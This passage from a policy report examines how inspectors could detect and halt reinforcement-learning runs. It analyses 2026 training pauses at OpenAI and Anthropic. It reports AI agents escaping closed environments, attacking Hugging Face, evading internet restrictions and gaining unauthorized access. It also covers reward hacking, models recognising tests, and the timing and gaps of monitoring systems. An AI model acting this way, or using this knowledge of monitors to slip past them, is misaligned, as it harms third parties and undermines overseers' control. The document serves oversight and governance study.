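Generation takes up most of the chips partly because it uses them inefficiently. Developers also throw away attempts at questions that the model always or never gets right, so INTELLECT-2 kept generating until it had a full batch of useful attempts. Jaghouar and colleagues put the compute for generation at 4.5 times that for training. If they counted operations performed, the volunteers' computers must have generated more than 13 tokens for every token the cluster trained on. That seems high, and the ratio may instead describe the capacity of the chips. INTELLECT-3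 split its chips similarly, with 44 eight-chip servers for generation and 16 for training.

So roughly three quarters or more of the hardware in these runs was literally doing inference. INTELLECT-3 used the same kind of server software that companies use to answer customers' requests.

The chips that generate attempts also need to exchange little data. In pretraining, all the chips work on the same update, combine their results, and wait for the slowest one before going on. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a typical run in which this happens about once a second. At that rate, a pretraining cluster would combine its results about 1,300 times in the 22 minutes between INTELLECT-2's deliveries of weights. Mixture-of-experts models add traffic, because chips holding different experts must exchange data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026)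 describes such exchanges in pretraining. It describes a different layout for RL, in which one part of the system trains the model and a pool of separate engines generates attempts.

The contrast is not absolute. Jaghouar and colleagues cite a method that cuts communication in pretraining by up to a factor of 100, though they expect communication to become a bottleneck again as models grow. For now, a frontier pretraining run still uses many tightly linked chips working in step for months.

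Inference is also so common that a reinforcement-learning run would take place amid a large amount of similar activity. Even before ChatGPT became popular, inference took 60% of Google's machine-learning energy and 65% of the energy for a Meta language model, according to company figures cited in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025).

### What an inspector could observe

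No single observation reliably separates the three activities, but several together might:

| What the inspector looks at | Pretraining | RL | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement of chips | One large, tightly linked group | A linked group for training and a pool of separate servers | Separate servers |
| Network traffic | Constant exchange among all chips | Constant exchange in the training group, and regular deliveries of weights to the pool | Requests in, answers out |
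| Power use | Regular dips, about once a second | Steady in the pool, with a slower cycle of updates in the training group | Rises and falls with demand |
| Weights | Change with every update | Change with every update, and the pool reloads them | Stay fixed between releases |
| Records | A text dataset and a falling prediction error | Repeated attempts at the same tasks, with scores | Customer accounts and requests |

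Counting chips is the crudest of these checks. It shows how much computing a company could do, but not what it is doing.

Power use is a more informative sign of a reinforcement-learning run. Customers' requests come in bursts, which can make a chip's power use swing between idle and near-peak levels, according to *AI Load Dynamics* (2025). INTELLECT-3's software replaced each finished attempt with a new one immediately, so the load stayed constant. But a company using a model to process a large batch of documents overnight would also have a constant load.

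The best sign that a pool of servers belongs to an RL run is probably that the model weights on them keep changing. An inspector could detect this with a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of a file does, without reading the weights themselves. Each of INTELLECT-2's volunteer machines computed a checksum of the weights file it had downloaded. A company that claimed only to be serving a finished model could give inspectors the checksum of its weights, and they could verify later that it was still the same.

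Prime Intellect also had a way to check which weights had produced an answer. As a volunteer's machine generated text, it recorded a compressed trace of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A checking machine then ran the finished text through the correct weights and compared the traces, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Recording the traces slowed generation by about 1%. The company wanted to catch volunteers who substituted a cheaper model, but an inspector could use the same method to test a developer's claim that its model's weights were fixed. A few steps of RL might change the weights too little for the test to detect, and the test covers only the answers that the developer hands over.

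Records and staff could settle many doubtful cases. In RL, the model's answers go to a scoring program and then to the training group, not to a customer. INTELLECT-3's training ran the model's code for programming tasks in more than 4,000 isolated environments at once, and engineers would know what such a system was for. However, Kimpson and colleagues point out that interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on trusting the staff, while chip logs and network taps depend on trusting hardware under the company's control. An inspector could avoid relying on either by using their own power meter.

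For rented chips, a cloud provider could keep the records. Ansari notes that this suits training better than inference, because a training customer is usually large, identifiable and committed to a long job. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, and monitoring them would intrude on users' privacy. An RL customer who rents a whole cluster looks like a training customer, but one who buys the generation separately may look like an inference customer. Ansari examined 20 ways of governing inference and found that 15 have a technical basis already in commercial use, but none was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

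### How accurately existing methods classify chip use

Researchers have begun to test some of these signals. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and used them to build a program that tells training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work.

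Training is recognisable partly because it uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. Training on several chips was even easier to recognise, because the chips exchange data in a distinctive pattern. But the method works only if secure hardware prevents the company from falsifying the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an H200. From five-second recordings, their program sorted training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to it. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip spends most of its time moving data and draws less power. But somebody has to install a probe on the chip and guard it.

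A power meter for a whole building would be less intrusive. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the regular rhythm of training in simulated data on data-centre power use. When operators weren't trying to hide anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a data centre that wasn't training models would set off about three false alarms a day, but combining a day's readings reduces the risk of a false alarm to roughly one in a thousand. The simulated inference is the weakest part of the evidence, because the team had no real measurements to check it against. Real inference can also have a regular rhythm, especially when servers process large batches.

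These results may not carry over to RL. Rahman and Tajdari's list of 867 training runs includes ordinary training and fine-tuning but no RL, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only fine-tuning. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's study contained at least one complete weight update, which is the clearest signal. INTELLECT-2 updated its weights eight times in about 22 minutes, or once every 165 seconds, so most five-second recordings would have missed that signal. The building-level method has a similar limitation. It searches for cycles of roughly half a second to three seconds and does not cover runs whose chips don't work in step, although in the simulations it could detect training that drew only a fifth of the AI power, which is about the share INTELLECT-2 devoted to training.

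The part of an RL run that does the training may still be recognisable. The training clusters for both INTELLECT models split the model across chips in the same general way as 152 of Rahman and Tajdari's runs. If Rahman and Tajdari's program recognised the training chips and classified the rest as inference, it would flag about a quarter of the servers in INTELLECT-3's RL run. An inspector who added up only the flagged computation would badly underestimate the run's size, but finding that quarter would be enough to stop the run.

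Another approach does not require examples of RL. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a program only on the electrical current that GPUs draw during permitted work (inference and idling), so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of prohibited training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds. This method would suit a rule that allowed only inference at a site, though chips generating attempts for RL might still pass as doing permitted work. The method also depends on the declared work being recorded completely and honestly.

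Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when inspectors monitor many chips. Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 10,000 chips produced false alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips and over longer periods, then compare those patterns with the company's records.

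### Where a run begins and ends

An inspector checking whether an RL run exceeds a limit may find it unclear where the run starts or ends. INTELLECT-2's RL continued from the RL that QwQ's developer had already done. INTELLECT-3's run has no obvious end, because the model's scores were still rising when Senghaas and colleagues released it, and they planned to keep training. If they resume from the same weights a month later, a rule for single runs could count that as a new run, while the EU's cumulative total would include both.

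The run has no natural pause for testing the model. INTELLECT-3's servers loaded new weights while still generating text, so several versions of the model could contribute to a single attempt at a task. The team discarded an attempt only if more than eight versions had contributed to it.

The boundary becomes even less clear if a company keeps training a model while customers are using it. Katz, an investor, writes in the blog post *Prime Intellect* that companies can now run the RL loop continuously in production. The post is partly a sales pitch, but nothing in the method prevents this. A company that used 10^20 FLOP a day on updates would reach the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP after 100 days without starting any single large run. A rule could deal with this by limiting the total compute used to change a model's weights over, say, a year.

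Anyone drafting such a rule would have to decide whether the answers given to customers count as RL attempts. In the earlier example, a model with 10^11 parameters gives 500 million long answers a day, and writing them takes about 10^24 FLOP a day. If the company then trained on the most useful 1% of them, the training would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a day. If the rule also counted the compute used to write all the answers, the model's total would grow by 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about ten days, compared with about eleven months if it counted only the training.

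Stopping continual training would be simpler than measuring it. The company could switch off the updates and leave customers with the last version, but that would not stop every kind of learning. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, notes that an agent can store the results of one piece of reasoning and use them in another, which makes it unclear what counts as a single inference run. An agent with a growing collection of solved problems could get better at its work while the checksum of its weights stayed the same.

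### Whether the runs that matter would be visible

RL runs may be easier to recognise when they train the most powerful models. Only a few companies do RL at the frontier, and by 2025 at least one of them, xAI, described its RL as comparable in scale to pretraining. A run like that needs a large data centre and many engineers, so inspectors would know where to look. Even Prime Intellect, which had argued that RL was well suited to scattered computers, went on to train a larger model on a single cluster. The cluster's links ran at 400 gigabits a second, nearly 700 times the average speed at which the company had sent out INTELLECT-2's weights. Intel Capital, one of its investors, says Prime Intellect plans ever-larger clusters and RL runs.

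But inspectors would see a large RL run mainly as a large amount of computing, and the same few companies also run enormous numbers of chips for their customers. Inspectors would still need access to records or weights to tell how many of those chips were generating attempts for RL. They could reasonably demand that access from a handful of known companies, but not from everyone who owns a few hundred chips.

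How much a small run matters depends on the model it starts from. INTELLECT-2 added about two points to a model that had already had extensive RL, so failing to detect a run like that would matter little to an inspector. R1-Zero's RL used 512 chips for eight days and turned a strong base model into one of the best reasoning models of its time. The runs most worth finding may therefore be small ones on powerful base models that have had little RL, particularly if the weights are public and anyone with a modest cluster can start a run.

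## What OpenAI halted between July and October 2026

An outsider may struggle to recognise an RL run, but the company that owns the chips can switch it off. OpenAI did this several times between July and October 2026, after agents it was training or testing got out of closed environments and acted on the internet without permission, in one case attacking the AI company Hugging Face. The halts show what a stop aimed at the later stages of development looks like. OpenAI also published some data on what happened to its chips.

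### Which stages stopped

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the container service it used for training (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Containers are isolated software environments where models can run code, which RL on programming tasks requires, so closing the shared service interrupted many runs at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

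This first halt covered both the attempts that models write during RL and tests of models whose weights no longer changed, because both can involve running code. It therefore did not follow the usual division into stages. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

The second halt was a two-week pause in RL on OpenAI's newest models intended for release. During the pause, the company attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses, fixed what it found and extended its monitoring. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) places the pause in late July. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI did not answer questions about when the pause began.

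On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions on one unreleased model, Astra. Early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires strong safeguards for such a model while it is still in development. OpenAI allowed Astra to run only in its most secure research environments and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A significant number of these jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

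OpenAI's largest planned RL run was also on hold on 18 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experimental ones. The internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had also been in training since 28 August, so it may have come from the restarted run. If so, the delayed model was solving a famous mathematics problem little more than a week after the restart.

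The last halt was the broadest. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got round its internet restrictions. It then paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, went further and said that all inference for those models had stopped, according to Kahn. During the halt, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not quite meet its safety standard (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

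OpenAI resumed RL and internal inference on 1 October, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a report from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Frontier training now had to run without internet access. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Accounts of the restart refer to RL in general and do not specifically mention the large run that had resumed in August.

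### Whether pretraining stopped too

OpenAI probably kept pretraining throughout. When it described the summer halts, it named RL, evaluations and inference with tools, but not pretraining. *Path to Astra* mentions pretraining only as one of the stages at which OpenAI worked on the model's alignment.

The September statement is less clear. "Training" would include pretraining, but the phrase "with tool-use" may apply to training and evaluation as well as to inference, and pretraining involves no tools. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the work that OpenAI resumed on 1 October was RL and internal use of its models, which suggests that these were what it had stopped. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a better base than Astra's, which would fit with uninterrupted pretraining, though OpenAI could have finished the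 base model before the halts.

A July ban on new pretraining runs would therefore have stopped work that OpenAI seems to have considered safe enough to continue, but not the work that worried the company, because all of that used models that had already finished pretraining.

### Why the danger lay in RL and tool use

In RL with tools, unlike in pretraining, a model issues commands that a computer carries out before anyone has tested the model's latest weights. RL can also encourage the model to misuse those commands through reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. If a model gets a better score by looking up the answer on a server it was supposed to leave alone, RL will make it more likely to do so again, unless the scoring program detects this. OpenAI listed reward hacking and unauthorised access among the behaviours it was trying to train out of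 its models.

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and on frontier models in internal use. It considered these the riskiest because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Its monitoring did not cover all other training and inference that used tools.

A finished model can misbehave as well. OpenAI tested this by giving models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and adding decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its normal safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra never did. The models' weights did not change during these tests, so a rule that stopped only training would have allowed the tests to continue. This helps explain why OpenAI halted evaluations and inference along with RL.

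The new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. So up to an hour could pass before anyone stopped a dangerous run. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project wrote an average of about 1.5 billion tokens an hour. An hour's delay would hardly matter for a pretraining run, but it might give a large group of agents enough time to attack another company's computers.

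The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. That overhead matters, but not doing the RL at all would be a much bigger loss.

### What happened to the chips

In September, OpenAI published data on how the August restrictions had affected its chip use. In the week after 7 August, the number of chips assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to RL on other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

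These three figures are enough to work out how much RL stopped overall. Let A be the chips assigned to Astra-class models before the restrictions and O the chips assigned to the others. Then

0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips. The unreplaced part of the fall, as a share of the total, was

(0.15 × 0.592 × A) ÷ (A + 2.9 × A) ≈ 2.3%

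The same result looks like this if the original total is set at 100:

| RL workloads in OpenAI's data | Before 7 August | Change | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | −59.2% | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | +17.2% | 87.3 |
| All models | 100 | −2.3% | 97.7 |

OpenAI more than halved RL on its most dangerous model, but its total RL fell by about 2%. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work to other models, as its staff reported. It expects the same to happen whenever a company introduces new controls, because the chips remain valuable.

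The restrictions may not have caused the whole rise. The two-week pause in RL on models intended for release seems to have ended at about the same time, so some of the 17.2% may be work that would have resumed anyway. The data also cover only one week, and the starting point was unusual because RL had already fallen sharply after the July shutdown. Most of the Astra-class runs between 20 July and 6 August tested new safety and security measures, so some of the Astra work that disappeared the following week was probably safety testing.

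The data also don't measure capability. A chip training an older model is just as busy as one training Astra, but it may contribute much less to the next frontier model. The published figures don't show what OpenAI's researchers did during the restrictions. If they moved to less useful experiments, the restrictions slowed the company down by more than 2%. If they solved problems they would also have faced with Astra, the restrictions may have slowed it down very little.

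When OpenAI closed the container service in July, total RL compute dropped sharply and stayed down until teams had adapted their work to the restored system. The August restrictions had a very different effect because they left researchers with plenty of other models to train, whereas nearly all of them needed the container service. Some of the chips left idle by RL in July may have been used for pretraining or other work that the RL data doesn't cover.

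Both halts stopped what they targeted, but only the one that affected a shared service seems to have reduced total RL by much. That difference matters to anyone who wants to slow a company's progress and not just prevent a particular hazard.

### How research continues while training is stopped

While a run is halted, a company's researchers can still write code, prepare data, test ideas on smaller models and analyse earlier results. They can also get help from AI agents, which OpenAI's researchers were using heavily by the summer of 2026.

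In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this equals 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours a person works. The figure includes agents that run in parallel, including those started by other agents. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

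An agent-workday is worth less than a researcher's workday. An agent can spend hours on something useless, and people still choose what to investigate and which results to pursue. OpenAI looked at tasks that agents had completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. In more than half, a person had stepped in at least once. Agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments, and did very little high-level planning.

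Even so, they make it easier to use a halt productively. In August, when OpenAI's largest RL run was on hold for most of the month, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025. The company links the increase to greater use of its coding agents but notes that it also had much more compute than in 2025. When the large run started, it could benefit from anything researchers had learned in the meantime. Delaying one run by several weeks may therefore delay overall progress by less than that.

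That depends on whether the halt also covers the agents. A coding agent is a model using tools, so the September halt should have stopped researchers from using OpenAI's most capable models as agents, though they could presumably have used weaker ones. A ban on pretraining would not restrict the agents, so researchers could still use the best existing model to improve RL methods, build training tasks and write the code for the next run.

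### Doubts about the motive and the evidence

One commenter on the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* thought the pause was an excuse for disappointing finances rather than a response to safety concerns, but gave little evidence. A chip shortage is a more concrete alternative explanation. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September, heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a coordinated slowdown with staff. A company short of chips might want to move some from research to serving customers. But the shortage came after the July and August halts, and the August data show chips moving to other RL, not to customers.

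Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, gives a simpler commercial explanation: OpenAI had to fix its agents because nobody will keep buying unreliable products. This is compatible with a real concern for safety, but it suggests that a company will end such a halt once its products are reliable enough to sell, which may be sooner than the public would like.

OpenAI's rules leave the decision with the company. An internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* points out that there is no outside referee, and that Anthropic withdrew a similar promise to pause in February on the grounds that stopping unilaterally would leave the world less safe. The US government showed little interest in that role. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI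 pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes President Trump as saying of the September halt that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

The public also had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what had stopped, and usually got it late. OpenAI announced the two-week RL pause on 18 August, after it was over. It restarted RL on 1 October, but Reuters reported the restart only on 23 October. Anthropic is an even clearer example of late disclosure. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent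 hacks*). By then it had resumed most of the work.

Two leading AI companies stopped important training runs for weeks, and the public learned of it from the companies themselves. If outsiders can't tell that a run has stopped, they probably couldn't tell that a company had secretly continued one. Power meters or access to records might help, but neither was part of these halts.

Forlini also noted that the new safeguards OpenAI announced in August were hard to assess, because the company had not yet published a full technical account of the July attack. A month later another agent reached the internet, which suggests that the safeguards were not enough. In November, OpenAI began to admit outside assessors from four organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they examine its safeguards, its monitoring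 and the alignment of its models. This should make it easier to judge how safe a run is, but confirming that a run is off is a different task.

### What a pretraining stop would free

A ban on pretraining would leave a developer with the same choice OpenAI's researchers had in August, but with far more chips. Pretraining clusters have faster links between chips than most of an RL run needs, so they would also work for RL. The developer could also use them to generate synthetic data, run research agents or serve customers.

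Suppose a developer divides its chips equally between pretraining and RL, which is roughly the split that xAI's chart showed for Grok 4. If it moved 85% of its pretraining chips to RL, as in OpenAI's August data, it would have 1.85 times as many chips for RL as before. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI expected for RL compute, this would take

log 1.85 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.44 years

The ban would bring forward a little over five months of growth in RL, but only once. The developer would also find the switch harder than OpenAI's researchers did, because it would need many new tasks for its models to practise on, whereas they moved from one RL run to another.

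A ban on pretraining would still slow the developer down, but by less than the number of cancelled pretraining runs would suggest. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the most efficient split gave RL between 20% and 28% of total compute, so a company already spending half its compute on RL would move further from the best mix by shifting more there. If its base model limits what RL can achieve, the extra chips would also become less useful as it approached that limit.

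A ban could include conditions on how the freed chips are used. OpenAI recommends that discussions about the pace of AI cover how best to use compute that falls under new controls. Anthropic has said it will concentrate on security and alignment research while it delays its own pretraining. But safety researchers also run RL experiments, on the same chips and often with the same software, so an inspector enforcing such a condition would need to know each run's purpose as well as its size.

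## Proposals to stop by safety evidence, capability or company instead of training stage

When OpenAI restricted RL on its most capable model, its researchers moved most of the chips to RL on other models. A ban on pretraining would encourage developers to do the same on a larger scale, moving chips to work the ban doesn't cover. Several proposals avoid this weakness because they don't depend on recognising a pretraining run. They would stop work when the developer can't show it is safe, when the model is too capable, or under rules that apply to the whole company.

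OpenAI made two of the four proposals below, and Anthropic made one. The other comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What must stop | Reach over RL and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Missing or rejected safety documents, or an unanswered alert | Senior staff, each with a veto | The RL run | RL directly, inference through monitoring |
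| OpenAI's shared limits | A model nears a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Not settled | Progress past the threshold | Depends on how developers measure capability |
| Anthropic's August position | The safeguards in its risk report fail | Anthropic | Work on its most capable models | Both |
| Company-based regulation | The developer's size, such as its research spending | A regulator | Whatever the law specifies | Both |

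### Safety documents before reinforcement learning

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September 2026, while its own frontier training was halted. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The amount of compute doesn't matter, so a short run on a strong base model would need documents too. According to 华尔街见闻, they must cover three areas:

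- **Alignment training.** The team checks its data and scoring programs, and uses AI agents to find and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. It also tracks whether the model behaves differently because it has recognised a test.
- **Containment.** The team secures the closed environments in which the model runs, and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses. It stores tamper-proof records of what agents do in RL, evaluations and internal use.
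- **Monitoring.** A system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour and sends out alerts with a deadline. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Another staff member then writes a dissent report, pointing out holes in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team has to answer it. The documents go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan to immediately pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

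This falls short of a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that the controls on it are strong enough, that it can be trusted despite being capable, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. OpenAI's containment and monitoring would support the argument about controls, and its alignment work would support the argument about trust. But a description of safeguards becomes a safety case only when someone argues that they are sufficient. Under the proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers would explain why a system does not pose an unacceptable risk. 华尔街见闻 mentions no level of risk at which OpenAI's leaders would have to use their veto.

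OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. RL makes this harder still, because the team writes the safety case before the run changes the model. The automatic pause helps because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the change.

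The guidelines also have the opposite gap to a pretraining ban. A company would need these documents before starting RL, but it could pretrain a far stronger base model without writing any of them.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's monitoring since August has covered all inference with Astra, as well as training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But the reviews depend on a change in who uses the model, so going from 100 agents to 10,000, as OpenAI did in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, would not obviously require a new one.

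### Shared limits and perplexity

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits would apply even to a well-behaved model because, they argue, something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

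The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can reliably track what its model is doing. But Faisal points out that Altman and Brockman give no number for that threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all, which is fair for now because a developer can't break a limit that has no number.

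Perplexity is the most likely basis for a numerical threshold. OpenAI calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other tests. Pachocki favours it because he considers pretraining the main source of a model's abilities. A developer can measure it as soon as the base model is finished, before RL gives the model tools. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on FLOP doesn't account for. For that reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute.

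Mowshowitz also says a perplexity threshold misses "at least half the picture", because it measures only pretraining. A threshold set anywhere between the losses of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were both more capable. It would also miss capability gains from extra inference and better scaffolding, which don't change a base model's perplexity.

A fixed perplexity limit would therefore become less strict every year. Ivanov found that open-weight models with equally good base models still gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. If that rate applied at the frontier, a limit left unchanged for two years would let capability rise by about

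2 × 6.9 ≈ 14 points

That is nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. Anyone who wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep tightening the perplexity limit.

Developers could also game a limit based on perplexity. They normally want perplexity to be as low as possible, but under a limit they would want it to be high. If the test text were code, as OpenAI's is, a company could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because the test text comes from its private codebase.

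Perplexity would work better as a way to decide which base models need closer supervision. A rule could require safety documents for every RL run on a base model whose loss is below some threshold. The threshold would only have to identify the base models on which RL might be dangerous, not measure what RL adds. A threshold below GPT-4.5's loss would have covered Astra's RL but not o3's.

### Anthropic's argument for carrying on

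According to Axios, Anthropic said in mid-August 2026 that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run should not continue until senior staff have accepted the case for continuing. Anthropic had already written its case and saw a reason to stop only if the safeguards failed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case in form. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If one did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

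Some invented numbers show how these last two claims work together. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk is

0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8%

If the first figure were 10%, the risk would be 4%, so most of the reassurance comes from the claim that the misalignment isn't there. Anthropic bases that claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the new models, and tests of those models. But it also says this evidence might mislead, because a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

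The argument covers every stage, because the safeguards include monitoring of training, evaluations and internal use. Its weakness is that it depends on Anthropic following those safeguards. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) contrasts the company's position with its training pause.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic blamed its operational security and two failings in the models that it had described in earlier reports on them: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

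This shows that a stop triggered by failed safeguards comes only after they have failed and someone has noticed. It doesn't strictly refute the August position, because the safeguards had failed.

Anthropic's public position then changed. In September its chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but said this did not mean halting training. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but on the same day he announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Neither step prevents RL on the base models Anthropic already has.

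### Rules that apply to the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers based on the kind of company they are rather than on any particular model. The rules might apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research passed a threshold. A regulator could then supervise the company's pretraining, RL, weight security and staff use of unreleased models. Nobody would have to decide whether midtraining is part of pretraining, or how to count the compute of a model distilled from ten others.

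Such a regulator could also address the shifting of chips that weakened OpenAI's August restrictions. If a limit covered all of a company's frontier work, the company would gain nothing by moving chips from one model to another. But the size test determines only which companies the law covers. Legislators would still have to decide what justifies a halt, so they would again have to consider safety evidence, capability and compute.

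A size test would also miss small developers. R1-Zero's RL cost only about $200,000 in chip time, so a small company could repeat it on V3's published weights and stay far below any spending threshold meant for OpenAI or Anthropic. A revenue test, like the one California uses for its stricter duties, could miss a start-up that spends billions on research before it sells anything.

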